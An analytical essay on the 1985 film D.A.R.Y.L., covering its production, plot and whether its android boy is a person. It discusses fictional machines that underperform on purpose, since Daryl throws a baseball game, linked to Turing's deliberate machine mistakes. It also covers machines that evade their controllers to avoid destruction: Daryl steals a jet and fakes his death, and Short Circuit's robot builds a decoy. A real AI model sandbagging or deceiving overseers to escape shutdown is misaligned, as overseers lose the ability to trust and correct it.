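# D.A.R.Y.L. (1985), the film about an android boy the military wants destroyed

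## How the film was made and what happens in it

*D.A.R.Y.L.* is a family science fiction film about a ten-year-old boy whose brain is a computer. Simon Wincer directed it, and Paramount Pictures released it in the United States on 14 June 1985. The title stands for Data Analysing Robot Youth Lifeform, the name of the secret American military project that created the boy, who is called Daryl. When the story opens, he has lost his memory. A childless couple take him in and grow fond of him without knowing where he came from. Scientists then take him back to the laboratory, where they find that he has developed feelings, and the military orders his destruction.

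### The makers and the shoot

The screenplay began when Gabrielle Kelly, who became the film's co-producer, met Jeffrey Ellis, a writer who needed exposure, in a copy shop. This account comes from *Rescued from the Scrapyard*, a 2023 documentary that Orndorf (2024) summarises in *D.A.R.Y.L. 4K Blu-ray Movie Review*. John Heyman joined as producer, and the script became a "Pinocchio" story during rewrites. Orndorf does not say whose idea that was. David Ambrose and Allan Scott share the screenplay credit with Ellis, so it was probably one of them. Scott takes credit for the acronym.

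"Pinocchio" is also as near as Orndorf's summary comes to a statement of what the writers meant by the film. The comparison does hold up on the screen. Kimball, in *HTF Review*, made it independently in 2004, when he called the film a reworking of the classic after watching a DVD with no extras on it at all. Another model is just as visible, though here the evidence comes from critics and not from the makers. Steven Spielberg's *E.T. the Extra-Terrestrial* had set off a wave of films for children, and The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *D.A.R.Y.L.* traces to it the strange being who finds shelter in a suburb, dies and comes back. Even Marvin Hamlisch's music reminds Orndorf of John Williams, who scored *E.T.*

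Ambrose, who came from Lancashire, England, later wrote novels, some of which resemble this story. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Ambrose, David* describes the same basic chase between human and created protagonists throughout his fiction. In *Coincidence* (2001), one of a pair of doubles turns out to be a computer programme. It is unclear how much of the 1985 script Ambrose wrote.

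Wincer was an Australian with more than 200 hours of television behind him. The Australian Film Institute had nominated him for two of his features, *Harlequin* (1980) and *Phar Lap* (1983), and he went on to direct the Western miniseries *Lonesome Dove* and the family film *Free Willy*. The studio claimed in its press notes that the production auditioned hundreds of boys across the United States for the part of Daryl. An excerpt of those notes survives on a fan site as the Barret Oliver Archive's *The Impact of DARYL* (2008). The part went to Barret Oliver, an eleven-year-old who had already played one of the leads in *The NeverEnding Story*. Oliver mostly remembered a long wait. He told Van Hise (1985), in *Hot Young Star Barret Oliver Thrills Audiences Worldwide*, about a second interview in New York and then a third, on the way home from promoting *The NeverEnding Story* in Amsterdam.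 His first test for the role came before he started on *Cocoon*, the Ron Howard film he also made in Florida.

Mary Beth Hurt and Michael McKean play the foster parents, Joyce and Andy Richardson. Danny Corkill, who was ten, plays their neighbours' wisecracking son Turtle Fox, who becomes Daryl's best friend. Amy Linker plays Turtle's older sister and Colleen Camp their mother. TASCOM, a fictional government organisation, built Daryl. Josef Sommer plays Dr. Jeffrey Stewart, one of Daryl's creators, Kathryn Walker plays Stewart's colleague Dr. Ellen Lamb, and Ron Frazier plays General Graycliffe, who speaks for the military. Sommer was a slightly odd choice because, as Fast Rewind's *D.A.R.Y.L. Movie Review* points out, directors often cast him as a villain, so viewers who knew his other films had good reason to distrust Stewart when he first appeared.

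The database of the film channel TCM gives 2 January 1985 as the first day of shooting, which left only a little over five months to film, edit, add the effects and release the film. Oliver spent about a month and a half of that in Florida. He then flew to London for effects shots and what he called the "scientific stuff", which the crew filmed on sets at Pinewood Studios. After that he went to France, where the crew sent a car off a cliff for the opening.

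The crew filmed nearly all of Barkenton, the South Carolina town where the Richardsons live, in Orlando. The Richardsons' house and Turtle's are at 716 and 717 Euclid Avenue, and the boys play baseball in Delaney Park. Barkenton's city hall is in Dillsboro, North Carolina. The exterior of TASCOM, the Pentagon's secret laboratory, is an Orlando office building, and most of the interior was filmed at Pinewood. The crew also filmed at Disney's EPCOT Center, according to the Enzian Theater's *D.A.R.Y.L.*, an Orlando cinema's page for a fortieth-anniversary screening. Orndorf says the scenes in TASCOM's control centre were filmed at Disney World.

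The production had to close a freeway for the big car chase, in which Daryl drives. Oliver sat in the car for most of the interior shots and a handful of exterior ones. Stunt drivers did the rest, which Oliver told Van Hise he couldn't do. Michael Fink supervised the visual effects, and Dream Quest Images provided effects photography and matte paintings, which are painted backgrounds that extend a real set.

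Adrian Carr, the supervising editor, then had to work around mistakes and fit in new material, including a new opening. This may be the chase that ends with the French cliff, although Orndorf does not identify it. If so, the late addition is important to the film, because the audience learns from the chase, in the first minutes, that somebody with a helicopter wants this child. Movie Mistakes' *D.A.R.Y.L.* records at least one mistake that remained in the sequence, where the car is sometimes a four-door Nova and sometimes a two-door Buick.

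### The story

A helicopter chases a car down a mountain road. The driver, Dr. Mulligan, stops to tell the boy beside him to run, then drives on, goes over a cliff and dies. An elderly couple find the boy in the woods. He knows nothing about himself except that his name is Daryl, and he ends up in foster care with Joyce and Andy Richardson. He is polite, tidy and unusually good at everything he tries. He beats his friend Turtle at the video game *Pole Position*, hits home run after home run, and uses a cash machine to put more than a million dollars into Andy's account. Joyce feels unneeded until Daryl, on Turtle's advice, deliberately plays badly in a baseball game.

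Stewart and Lamb then arrive, posing as his parents, and take him to TASCOM in Washington, where he recovers his memory. Mulligan had worked on the project, lost faith in it and smuggled Daryl out. Daryl has come back with emotions that nobody programmed. Stewart lets the Richardsons and Turtle visit, and they learn that he is an android. The military, which wanted a soldier, considers the emotions a failure and orders "termination", the film's word for ending the project and destroying Daryl.

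Stewart escapes with Daryl instead. Lamb, who has insisted on calling Daryl "it", comes to believe that a machine becomes human "when you can't tell the difference anymore" (quoted on Movie Mistakes), and helps them get away. The next day, a pursuer shoots Stewart at a roadblock, and he dies of the wound. Daryl steals a jet from an air base and ejects before it blows up, so that TASCOM will believe he is dead. He lands unconscious in a lake and drowns, but Lamb restarts his brain in the hospital, and Daryl goes home to the Richardsons.

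### What Daryl is

TASCOM grew Daryl's living body in a laboratory. TV Tropes, a wiki about storytelling conventions, describes it as organic and almost identical to a human body. He eats, sleeps, and is growing up. Encyclopedia.com's entry *D.A.R.Y.L.* calls the body cloned, but "grown" is the safer word, because a clone would be a genetic copy of a particular person and the entry doesn't say whom.

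Daryl has a microcomputer in place of a brain. It gives him his reflexes and lets him do several things at once and break into other computers. It also explains his amnesia. Before the escape, Mulligan blocked Daryl's memories of his past without erasing them, so TASCOM can still recover them. The block left his abilities intact, so he can hit a baseball out of the park on his first swing without knowing how he does it. He can survive drowning because the computer can be restarted after his body stops breathing.

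"Robot" is an imprecise word for Daryl, although it appears in the acronym beside "Lifeform", which suggests a living thing. Most people associate robots with metal and motors, and destroying that kind of robot means scrapping equipment. To destroy Daryl, TASCOM would have to kill a healthy child's body. Duncan Shepherd, the *San Diego Reader*'s critic, prefers "android", an artificial being made to look human, which fits Daryl's appearance but leaves out his flesh. "Cyborg", a being that is part living body and part machine, comes closest, and Vinegar Syndrome's sales page for the 2023 disc uses it.

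Even "cyborg" needs a qualification, which TV Tropes supplies. Fictional cyborgs usually start out as people and have machinery added later, but Daryl has always thought and felt with a computer. The phrase "an electronically enhanced human", from Fast Rewind's review, wrongly suggests that the scientists improved an ordinary boy who already existed.

Daryl does not know he is an android for much of the film, and neither do the Richardsons. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction notes that he thinks he is just a small boy. This makes him different from Pinocchio, the model for his story, who knows he is a puppet and wants to be something else. During his months with the Richardsons, Daryl wants to know who his parents are and whether he has upset Joyce, which are a foster child's worries. He can hardly be accused of pretending, since he has no secret to protect. He has no reason until he is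 at TASCOM to ask the question that Movie Mistakes lists among the film's quotations, "Doctor, What am I?"

The Richardsons don't know what Daryl is at first, so they get to know him entirely through what he does, at the dinner table and on the baseball field, and they come to love him. If they had known from the start, they might have indulged him as people do a clever toy, or been too suspicious to grow fond of him. When they learn about his brain, they have already made up their minds about him and have to decide whether the news changes anything.

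Few viewers can have started the film without knowing that the boy was an android. The full stops in the title are a broad hint, and the British poster, which Film on Paper's *D.A.R.Y.L. / quad / UK* reproduces, carried the line "Why is he targeted for destruction?" Shepherd remarks that a viewer who had not heard about the android or the acronym would wait a long time to find out that the film is science fiction. So most people who bought a ticket spent the first hour watching a family judge the boy without knowing what he was.

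That fact can also be used against the Richardsons. Lamb's first explanation of Daryl is that "it" is merely learning to copy behaviour, and nothing that happens in Barkenton rules this out. A good copy could easily fool a couple who badly wanted a child, and if it had lost its memory, it could not warn them that it was a copy.

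## How the film argues that Daryl is a person

The film argues that Daryl is a person mostly through small domestic scenes. One of these, a baseball game in which he fails on purpose, is the best evidence against Lamb's suspicion. The film comes closest to a general argument in a single sentence that Lamb says after she has changed her mind.

### The baseball game

Joyce wanted a child to look after, but Daryl leaves her with nothing to do. Brooks (2018), in *D.A.R.Y.L. (1985)*, recalls him making his own breakfast and polishing his bedroom floor. Joyce draws away from him, which Brooks finds a little callous toward a foster child with amnesia. Daryl notices her coldness. When he excitedly tells her during a game how well he is playing, she shows no interest, and he begins to wonder whether he has hurt her.

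Daryl takes the problem to Turtle, who explains that grown-ups "have to think they are making progress with you". Turtle says that a boy should mess up now and then, though not badly enough to get hit, and that Joyce needs to feel useful. Encyclopedia.com gives a more selfish version of the advice, in which a few faults keep grown-ups from bothering you too much. Turtle probably means both. Daryl can hit a home run whenever he likes, but he follows the advice by playing badly and yelling about it, and Joyce comforts him.

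To play badly on purpose, Daryl has to see that Joyce is unhappy and connect her unhappiness with his own competence, which everybody else has been praising. Shepherd concludes from the baseball scenes that fallibility is sometimes "more efficient than perfection". "Efficient" is a slightly cold word, and it raises a doubt about whether the bad play shows that Daryl is a person, since he is performing. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction describes him as learning not to show his intelligence and coordination too obviously, and a machine that wanted to pass for a boy would have to learn the same thing.

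Alan Turing, the British mathematician, foresaw this trick. In 1950 he proposed judging a machine by whether a questioner can tell its conversation from a person's, now called the Turing test. He expected that a machine would give itself away by doing sums too fast and too accurately, and supposed that it would make mistakes on purpose. But Daryl doesn't yet know that he has anything to hide. He makes mistakes because he wants Joyce to feel better and, no doubt, to like him. Plenty of children let a parent help with something they could do alone for the same reasons.

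### The debriefing at TASCOM

After Stewart and Lamb take Daryl back, they review his months in Barkenton and ask him why he threw the game, which was a malfunction if judged as a test of reflexes. Daryl tells them he did it to relate to other people. They also discover other things nobody had programmed. He loves the Richardsons, can be afraid, and has a favourite flavour of ice cream.

Daryl's favourite ice cream flavour is stronger evidence that he is a person than it first appears, because having a favourite pleases nobody but him. When he threw the game, he pleased Joyce, and a machine might learn to please people simply because they reward it. He may have picked up his taste in ice cream from Turtle, but children get many of their tastes from their friends.

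Stewart is amazed and accepts Daryl's feelings as real. When he realises that Daryl misses the Richardsons, he invites them to visit, over Lamb's protests. Lamb thinks "it" is merely copying. Calling Daryl "it" more or less assumes the answer before she has looked at the evidence, but her position is not foolish. TASCOM built Daryl to learn, and a learning machine that lives with an affectionate family would probably pick up affectionate habits. Everything Daryl did in Barkenton fits that explanation about as well as it fits Stewart's.

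Lamb's explanation fits the TASCOM scenes less well. Nobody in the laboratory rewards Daryl for missing his foster parents, Joyce and Andy, and a machine that only copied the people around it ought to start copying the scientists. Daryl still wants Joyce and Andy. Habits can outlast the rewards that formed them, so this doesn't refute Lamb, but she now has to explain why the copied behavior continues with nobody there to please.

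Daryl's feelings also help Stewart's side because they surprised the people who built him. Kimball and Brooks both compare the film with *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, Steven Spielberg's 2001 film about a robot boy called David. David's manufacturer designs him to love, so a sceptic can call his love a product feature. Daryl's makers didn't design him to love, and the army that paid for him wanted nearly the opposite. Still, the lack of programming doesn't prove that he really feels anything, since software faults are unprogrammed too.

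The weak point in Lamb's explanation is the word "merely". In *Child machines*, a chapter on Turing's ideas about educating a machine, Proudfoot describes how babies learn to smile. At first the baby makes the face without meaning anything by it. An adult takes it for happiness and smiles back, and after many such exchanges the baby has learned to smile rather than just make the face. If copying and being misread at the start ruled out real feeling later, no human child could come to have real feelings.

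Proudfoot counts a smiling face as a real smile only if it belongs to a changing flow of expressions, occurs in suitable circumstances, such as meeting a friend, and goes with other actions that make it welcoming or cynical. People spoke in baby talk to Kismet, a robot head with childlike features built by Cynthia Breazeal, and apologised for disturbing it, but it had too little other behaviour for its "contented smile" to express contentment. Daryl's behaviour is rich enough to show his attachment to the Richardsons. He throws the game, is reluctant to leave them for his supposed parents, and misses them afterwards. Lamb would have to say that Daryl copied this whole pattern, including how a boy behaves when strangers take him away from home, which he can hardly have seen in Barkenton.

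### Daryl as a child machine

In 1950, Turing proposed something like Daryl's upbringing. He suggested that researchers simulate a child's mind and educate it, rather than try to write a program that simulates an adult's. As Proudfoot explains, he compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with little written in it and many blank pages. The teacher would train this "child machine" partly through signals that worked as rewards and punishments, and would use a separate, unemotional channel for other information.

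Turing wanted a teacher who was interested in the project but had no detailed knowledge of how the machine worked. The Richardsons don't even know there is a project. Turing also joked that the machine couldn't go to school because the other children would make fun of it, and said a highly competent schoolmaster should teach it instead. Daryl does go to school, and his most important teacher is another child, Turtle, who gives him advice that a competent schoolmaster would not.

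Daryl already knows a great deal when he arrives in Barkenton, so Turing's comparison of a child's mind to a mostly blank notebook doesn't suit him. Turing thought that an intelligent machine needed both discipline, which makes it follow instructions reliably, and initiative, which lets it try new combinations of what it knows and make its own choices. Daryl has plenty of discipline when the Richardsons meet him, and he gains initiative from them and Turtle. Turtle gives him a general rule about messing up, and Daryl applies it by playing baseball badly on purpose and adding an outburst. Turing pointed out that a teacher doesn't claim the credit when a pupil makes a discovery independently. By the same reasoning, neither Turtle nor TASCOM's programmers can take all the credit for what Daryl did for Joyce.

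Comparing Daryl to Turing's child machine doesn't make him a person, because Turing was writing about intelligence, and nobody at TASCOM denies that Daryl is intelligent. Turing called the training signals in one of his designs "pain" and "pleasure", but he said explicitly that these names did not presuppose feelings. In 1951 Anthony Oettinger wrote a program that learned which shops in a simulated world stocked which goods. He described it as a child machine, but deleting it would have hurt nobody. The comparison does make it easier to believe that Daryl could come home from Barkenton with abilities TASCOM never gave him, but it doesn't settle whether those abilities include feelings.

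### Behaviour, feelings and love

Lamb eventually takes Daryl's side and, with Stewart, fakes the operation that is supposed to dismantle him. She defends herself with the film's best-known line, which Movie Mistakes gives as "General, a machine becomes human when you can't tell the difference anymore." Her criterion depends only on what an observer can detect. Yet according to Fast Rewind, the scientists begin to regret taking Daryl when they see that he has developed human feelings, so Lamb may be giving General Graycliffe a different reason from the one that moved her. The film's third reason is that people who know what Daryl is love him. The film doesn't separate these reasons, although they would prove different things.

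If nobody could tell Daryl's behaviour from a child's, nobody could use his conduct as a reason to treat him worse than a child. The resemblance would also be good evidence, though not proof, that he has a mind, since people judge each other's minds in much the same way. But resemblance is an odd thing to demand of Daryl, who for long stretches behaves unlike any ordinary child. If it were the whole case for his personhood, that case would be weaker when he hit home runs than when he struck out.

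Feelings would be much stronger evidence that Daryl is a person than his resemblance to a human. If he is really afraid, then things can go badly for him, and TASCOM would wrong him by destroying him, whatever he looked like. E.T. looks nothing like a human child, but few people who saw Spielberg's film can have doubted that he was homesick. A writer in the online science fiction magazine Strange Horizons similarly says of the androids in Philip K. Dick's fiction that once an android has mastered empathy, neither the old distinctions nor the circuitry matters. Mastering empathy has to include caring about other people's feelings, since a confidence trickster can read them well without caring. Daryl seems to care about Joyce, but the evidence for this is again his behaviour.

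The Richardsons and Turtle learn the truth about Daryl at TASCOM and go on loving him. Their love proves that he matters to them and that destroying him would hurt them, as shooting the family dog might. It can't be what makes him a person, or an unloved foster child would be less of a person than a loved one. Daryl himself came close to being unloved when Joyce turned away from him. But their love is some evidence that he is a person, because they have lived with him and didn't change their minds after hearing the worst TASCOM could tell them about him.

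Films and folk tales often give love a larger role than this. In *Androids, Humanoids, and Other Science Fiction Monsters*, the anthropologist Schelde (1993) argues that science fiction films are a kind of modern folklore about people who fear that science will take away their souls, by which Schelde means roughly their individuality and free will. The pattern fits *D.A.R.Y.L.*, although the film is missing from the book's filmography and index. Both include *E.T.* and *Short Circuit* (1986), which is about a military robot that comes to life.

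Schelde starts with stories in which a human frees a bewitched creature by an act of love, often a kiss, which folklorists call the *fier baiser*. In Norwegian tales, a *huldre*, a beautiful woman with a cow's tail, is sad because she has no soul. If she marries a human man, she loses the tail at the altar and becomes fully human. Schelde sees the same figure in Rachel, the android in *Blade Runner* (1982) who doesn't know she is one. Schelde writes that Rachel is "not born with a soul" and has to earn it by learning to love and trust. *Making Mr. Right* (1987) is closer to Daryl's story. A company builds an android for solitary work in space, a woman teaches him about people, and he becomes so interested in love that he is no use for the mission.

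Daryl differs from the creatures in the folk tales Schelde retells in a way that supports his personhood. In those tales, only human beings can love and sacrifice selflessly, and the creature waits for one of them to do it. In Barkenton, Daryl makes the first sacrifice when he gives up looking good at baseball for the sake of Joyce, who has been cold to him. If a soul is individuality and free will, he already had one before she warmed to him.

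### Testing Lamb's criterion

Lamb's criterion looks like a one-sentence version of the Turing test. Both ask what an outside observer can tell instead of what goes on inside the machine. But in Turing's test, the questioner exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine, knows that one of them is a machine, and tries to identify it. The Richardsons spent months with Daryl, far longer than Turing had in mind, but they weren't trying to find out whether he was a machine. Nobody in Barkenton examines Daryl with that suspicion, but people at TASCOM do, and Lamb is the most suspicious of them. Her concession that he is a person is therefore stronger evidence than the Richardsons' affection.

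Turing's conclusion is also more modest than Lamb's. He concludes that a machine that does well in his test can think, or do something close to it, whereas Lamb concludes that the machine is human.

One objection to the "you can't tell" criterion is that it depends on who is observing. The Richardsons couldn't tell, while Stewart, who helped to build the brain, always could. Taken literally, the criterion makes Daryl human in Barkenton and a machine again when he reaches the laboratory. It would also count anything that fooled a gullible enough audience as human. Turing thought that whether we regard something as intelligent depends partly on our own "state of mind and training", but Proudfoot adds that we can still be wrong, which is why Turing wanted a test.

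Lamb can reply that she isn't gullible and hasn't forgotten the microcomputer. She knows more about Daryl's insides than almost anyone, has studied his behaviour with every reason to explain it away, and can no longer find a difference that would justify killing him. On this reading, her sentence is a rule for deciding under uncertainty. Nobody can look into another mind, Graycliffe's included, and the General risks killing a frightened child, while Lamb risks only sparing a very expensive machine.

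The film shows how unreliable an observer's impression can be. When Stewart and Lamb pose as Daryl's parents, the Richardsons let him go but later feel uneasy about how little concern the couple showed. The two humans were less convincing as parents than the android had been as a son.

The word "human" is also ambiguous. If it means a member of the human species, no behaviour can make Daryl one, and Lamb's statement is false. If it means a person, a being whose life and interests count for their own sake, then imitating humans well seems to be the wrong test. E.T. would fail it, and so would a Daryl who never learned to hide his abilities. The most charitable reading is that Lamb uses "human" as people do when they demand that a prisoner be treated as a human being, and that she offers one way for a machine to qualify without saying it is the only one. This reading makes her statement defensible,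 but the statement still gives no reason to count a machine as a person if it can feel but can't pass for human.

Casting Barret Oliver as Daryl also helps the film's argument. When Daryl looks hurt, the audience sees a real boy looking hurt, and has taken his side long before Lamb says anything about machines. Turing's test hides the machine so that its appearance can't affect the verdict. He saw little point in dressing a thinking machine in "artificial flesh", but the film comes close to doing that by giving the part to a child. People talked baby talk to Kismet, a cartoonish metal robot head, so viewers are unlikely to stay neutral about Oliver.

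In the film's defence, a real boy is the right casting for Daryl because his body is alive. Audiences can also take a machine's side without seeing a child's face, as they do with Johnny-5 in *Short Circuit*, a film Schelde finds charming. Schelde calls Johnny-5 "sweet but metallic". A sceptic could also argue that Daryl's face only removes a prejudice that viewers would otherwise feel against him. That is fair, but Oliver's expressions come from a human brain, so they can't show what a microcomputer would feel.

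### Death and revival

The ending is a harder test of Lamb's criterion than any of these objections. Turtle gets the drowned Daryl out of the lake, but hospital staff find no signs of life and declare him dead. In dialogue that Brooks quotes, Turtle insists that "Daryl is a robot and robots don't die." He explains that a human brain needs oxygen, but Daryl's brain is a microcomputer. Lamb proves him right by finding the body and restarting the brain.

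So Daryl lives because he still differs from a human boy, though Lamb told the General that the difference had vanished. The doctors can't tell him from a human, and their mistake would have killed him. If Lamb had taken her own words literally, she would have accepted their verdict that he was dead. In another strange reversal, Turtle, who has treated Daryl as an ordinary boy more consistently than anyone, now insists that his friend is a robot.

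Lamb needs to know about Daryl's microcomputer to save him, but she had decided he was worth saving before she got to the hospital. Similarly, a doctor needs to know that a child is diabetic, but the diagnosis doesn't make the child any less worth treating. To fit what Lamb does, the criterion she gave Graycliffe has to be narrowed to something like the claim that there is no longer any difference that bears on whether Daryl should live.

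Drowning stopped Daryl's body but left his computer intact, with his memories and attachments still in it, so Lamb could restart him. Termination would have destroyed those too, leaving Lamb nothing to restart. Someone at the Pentagon could argue that robots don't die and that switching one off therefore does no harm, but Daryl's return doesn't support that argument.

Schelde mentions folk tales in which somebody has to kill a wolf or a dragon before the young human trapped inside can step out. Daryl is freed in a similar way at the lake, because TASCOM stops looking for him once it believes he is dead. His story is closer to Pinocchio's, though it ends very differently. In Disney's 1940 film, the puppet also drowns, and the Blue Fairy wakes him as a boy of flesh and blood. Daryl wakes with the same computer in his head, and the Richardsons, who know it is there, take him home.

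## Why the military orders Daryl destroyed

General Graycliffe orders Daryl destroyed because of the same discoveries that convince Stewart the boy is a person. Stewart tells the Pentagon that Daryl loves people, can be afraid and has a favourite ice cream. The General doesn't dispute this. In dialogue that Brooks quotes, he says that baseball, friendships and ice cream preferences are "all right for America" but "hardly what we need at the Department of Defense."

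### The soldier the Pentagon wanted

The Department of Defense had paid for Daryl as the first stage of a weapon. Its officers tell Stewart that they now want an adult version, which would learn whatever the army taught it and become a "fearless, technically skilled, devastating soldier". Daryl has the technical skill, but he falls short of what they want because he is about ten years old and feels fear.

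Fear might make a soldier run away, and love makes Daryl want to be somewhere other than on a mission. His taste in ice cream is harmless, but a machine that has formed one preference of its own may eventually form others about its orders. A general should worry most about the baseball game, where Daryl could have hit the ball but chose to play badly because he thought it would help Joyce. Stewart can see kindness in that, but an officer would see a risk that Daryl will also fail on purpose when used as a weapon.

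General Graycliffe's disappointment in Daryl is reasonable. Armies have always had to work around ordinary soldiers' friendships and fears, and an artificial soldier with the same feelings is less than the General paid for. But an army sends home a recruit who is too gentle for the infantry, and scraps only equipment. Graycliffe treats Daryl as equipment even though he objects to Daryl for being too much like a human recruit.

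He talks about specifications and money, though secrecy would have been a better argument. Unlike a discharged recruit, Daryl would leave with a secret military computer in his head. Movie Mistakes quotes him complaining that a child with some chewing gum has defeated "your hundred million dollars of hardware". The line alone doesn't make clear whether the hardware is Daryl or the laboratory around him. According to TV Tropes, the military thinks of Daryl as a simple machine and has no qualms about disposing of him.

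The real Pentagon was also paying for machines that could adapt. *Strategic Computing* (1983), a plan from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, includes the story of a radar that failed when enemy aircraft arrived in groups of four and split up as they came over the horizon. The radar jittered around the middle of the group until it had lost all four planes, and programmers needed several days to correct it. DARPA wanted computers that could see, understand speech, plan and cope with such surprises, and it expected the first five years to cost about $600 million. It chose practical applications partly to show its military customers what the research was worth, according to the National Academies' *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002). *Computer technology*, in Issues in Science and Technology, lists robotic vehicles for the Army, a "pilot's associate"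 for the Air Force and battle management software for the Navy. By 1993 DARPA had spent more than $1 billion on the programme, according to the defence website War on the Rocks. None of these projects resembled Daryl, since DARPA hoped its robotic vehicle would see and steer at least as "lower animals" do and expected people to go on setting the objectives. It is unclear whether the screenwriters knew about the programme.

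### The scientists' choices

The film portrays the scientists much more favorably than the General. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, the scientists find Daryl and the military almost terminate him. TV Tropes counts the film as an exception to the convention that science is bad, because Daryl's creators argue that shutting him down would amount to murder. Schelde finds that most science fiction films deal with disasters that science and technology cause on Earth, but in *D.A.R.Y.L.* the danger comes from the military, the scientists' customer.

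This is generous to Stewart and Lamb. They must have known that the military was funding their project to develop a prototype soldier. They also took Daryl from a safe home by pretending to be his parents, which put him within the General's reach. Schelde says that Newt Crosby, the robot designer in *Short Circuit*, had peaceful uses in mind but accepted the military's laboratories and money because he cared most about creating something. Stewart may have accepted military support for the same reason.

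Mulligan, who died smuggling Daryl out, was the only one of the three who acted before the boy went to Barkenton. Daryl had not yet met his foster parents or played in the baseball game, and nobody at TASCOM seems to have known of any feelings in him. So Mulligan probably objected to the project's purpose, regardless of whether Daryl could feel.

Lamb, who had called Daryl "it", changes her mind the most and helps Stewart fake the operation to dismantle him. Her earlier coldness may have been useful, since it gave General Graycliffe little reason to suspect her. As Brooks points out, Graycliffe then rushes to check the data banks to make sure the computer is dead but never checks whether the body is, so Daryl gets out of the building alive. Brooks treats this as a plot hole, and it is one, but it fits Graycliffe's character because he thinks of Daryl as a computer he owns.

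Stewart, who helped build Daryl's brain, dies for his part in the escape. As Stewart is dying of a gunshot wound, Daryl says he regrets that nobody gave him the medical programming that could have saved him, a moment TV Tropes calls a tearjerker. TASCOM had given Daryl the reflexes to race a car but no knowledge of how to treat a wound. Armies need medics, so this was probably an oversight and not a policy.

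### Daryl uses his training

Daryl drives when he and Stewart are on the run. Brooks credits Daryl's skill to *Pole Position*, the video game he mastered with Turtle. If that is right, Daryl, the army's prototype, escapes the military using a skill he picked up from the boy next door, though his reflexes came from TASCOM.

On the night after Stewart's death, Daryl sneaks onto a military base and steals a Lockheed SR-71 Blackbird, a very fast reconnaissance jet. He contacts Turtle and tells him to come with his sister, Sherie Lee, to Blue Lake, a place both boys know. The Air Force tries and fails to intercept the plane. The military can also blow it up by remote control, and the countdown gives Daryl six minutes to reach the lake. He ejects just before the explosion.

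By then he has done more or less everything the film's tagline lists: flying a jet, racing a car and outsmarting a computer. The tagline, which appears in DVDCompare's *D.A.R.Y.L. (Blu-ray) (1985)*, adds, "The government created him and now they want him destroyed." Daryl's escape is about as good a demonstration as Graycliffe could want that feelings haven't spoiled the boy's abilities, even on a night when he has just lost Stewart and has every reason to be frightened. His feelings give him a reason to use those abilities to get home.

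The General could fairly reply that a superb soldier who steals a jet because he misses his foster parents is worse than a bad one, because he endangers his own side instead of just wasting money. On this view, Daryl's feelings make him impossible to command. But Daryl had shown no sign of rebellion before the Pentagon decided to take him apart. Although he hadn't wanted to leave Barkenton, he went with Stewart and Lamb and answered their questions at TASCOM. He stole the jet only after the Pentagon had ordered his destruction.

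### Brooks's objections

Brooks enjoyed the film but thinks the people running the project are terrible at their jobs. He asks what a "Youth Lifeform" was for if it wasn't going to grow up into an adult soldier, and he wonders whether the Pentagon expects Stewart to build pods that produce full-grown men. According to TV Tropes, Daryl's body does grow, so the army would have its adult in about eight years. Graycliffe might answer that he doesn't want to wait, or that nobody plans to send a prototype into battle. But then TASCOM would need a way to make an adult body without raising a child first, and apparently nobody in the film explains how.

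Brooks also suggests that the army could keep the project and raise its next soldier away from suburbia and "mom's apple pie". This would work if Daryl's feelings had come from Barkenton alone. But the next prototype would still have to learn soldiering from somebody, and soldiers also have friends and favourite ice creams. A machine built to learn from the people around it might well grow attached to them in a barracks, as Daryl did to the Richardsons. The army could isolate it, but then it would miss much of what people teach one another.

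Mulligan had shown that a scientist could block Daryl's memories without affecting his abilities. Brooks doesn't ask the General why the military can't block Daryl's memories of Barkenton and keep the expensive hardware. The best answer is that Daryl developed his feelings while his memory was already blocked, so if it were blocked again, he might grow attached to another family or to a kind sergeant.

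Brooks is right that the Pentagon's plan has a real weakness: it gives up on an expensive project too soon. The film's premise is still plausible, because a general who is angry about a failed weapon might well give that order. Brooks's advice would not have saved Daryl either, since the army could have scrapped him and raised his successor more coldly. The advice even supports Stewart's side a little, because if the next prototype's character would depend on who raised it, it is already less like a piece of equipment and more like a child.

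His complaints about security are more damaging, mostly to the ending. TASCOM can't find its prototype for months, although a children's home has taken in a lost boy who answers to the name Daryl. Brooks also expects the hospital to report the drowning, and the government already knows about the foster family, so a routine inquiry would find Daryl alive at their house. He doubts that any pilot would fly a jet that somebody else could blow up, and he points out that the jet is supposed to explode on leaving American airspace, yet Daryl comes down in a lake near his foster home. These complaints make the happy ending look rather temporary, but they don't weaken Graycliffe's reasons for wanting Daryl destroyed.

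### The machines in *WarGames* and *Short Circuit*

John Badham directed two films around the same time in which a military machine learns something its owners hadn't planned. *WarGames* (1983) opens with a drill in which many missile officers refuse to turn their launch keys, so engineers give control of the missiles to a computer that learns by fighting simulated wars. Graycliffe wants a soldier without fear for a similar reason. But the computer, Joshua, can't tell a simulation from a real war, and it nearly launches the missiles after a teenage hacker starts what he thinks is a game.

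The hacker and Joshua's inventor stop it by making it play tic-tac-toe against itself until it learns that some games have no winner. It then runs through every nuclear war it can devise, finds that nobody wins those either, gives up control, and offers its inventor a game of chess. Schelde thinks the film's answer is that logical machines make poor leaders because they lack compassion, imagination and unpredictability. But Joshua never acquires compassion. It calls off the war because it has worked out that it can't win. While it was trying to launch, the officers had sensibly discussed disconnecting it, but doing so would have fired the missiles. Once it has learned that nuclear war can't be won, they no longer have a reason to disconnect it.

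The robot in *Short Circuit*, Number 5, has more in common with Daryl. The critic Roger Ebert describes it as a "prototype battlefield weapon" that can find enemy targets and blast them with a laser. Its manufacturer sells the model to the military as a perfect soldier. In the words Schelde quotes, such robots "always obey orders and never ask questions." Number 5 escapes after being struck by lightning. It learns about death by accidentally crushing a grasshopper, and concludes that it will die too if the company takes it apart. The company wants it back for engineers to rebuild, but the head of security calls in the army to destroy it. Number 5 survives by building a decoy from spare parts for the soldiers to blow up, much as Daryl leaves the Air Force an empty jet.

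The soldiers who hunt Number 5 in *Short Circuit* have the excuse that their robot has a laser and is loose in the countryside, and that at first only the woman who took it in believes it is alive. General Graycliffe has no such excuse when he orders Daryl destroyed, because Daryl is an unarmed boy in a laboratory, and one of the scientists who built him has already reported that he can love and be afraid.

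## How the film was received, from 1985 to 2026

*D.A.R.Y.L.* cost about $10 million to make and took $7,840,873 at cinemas in the United States and Canada. Cinemas keep a large share of ticket sales, so the loss on the North American release was bigger than the difference. Barret Oliver won the Saturn Award for best younger actor, which the Academy of Science Fiction, Fantasy and Horror Films presented in 1986. The Youth in Film Awards nominated both Oliver and the film, but neither won.

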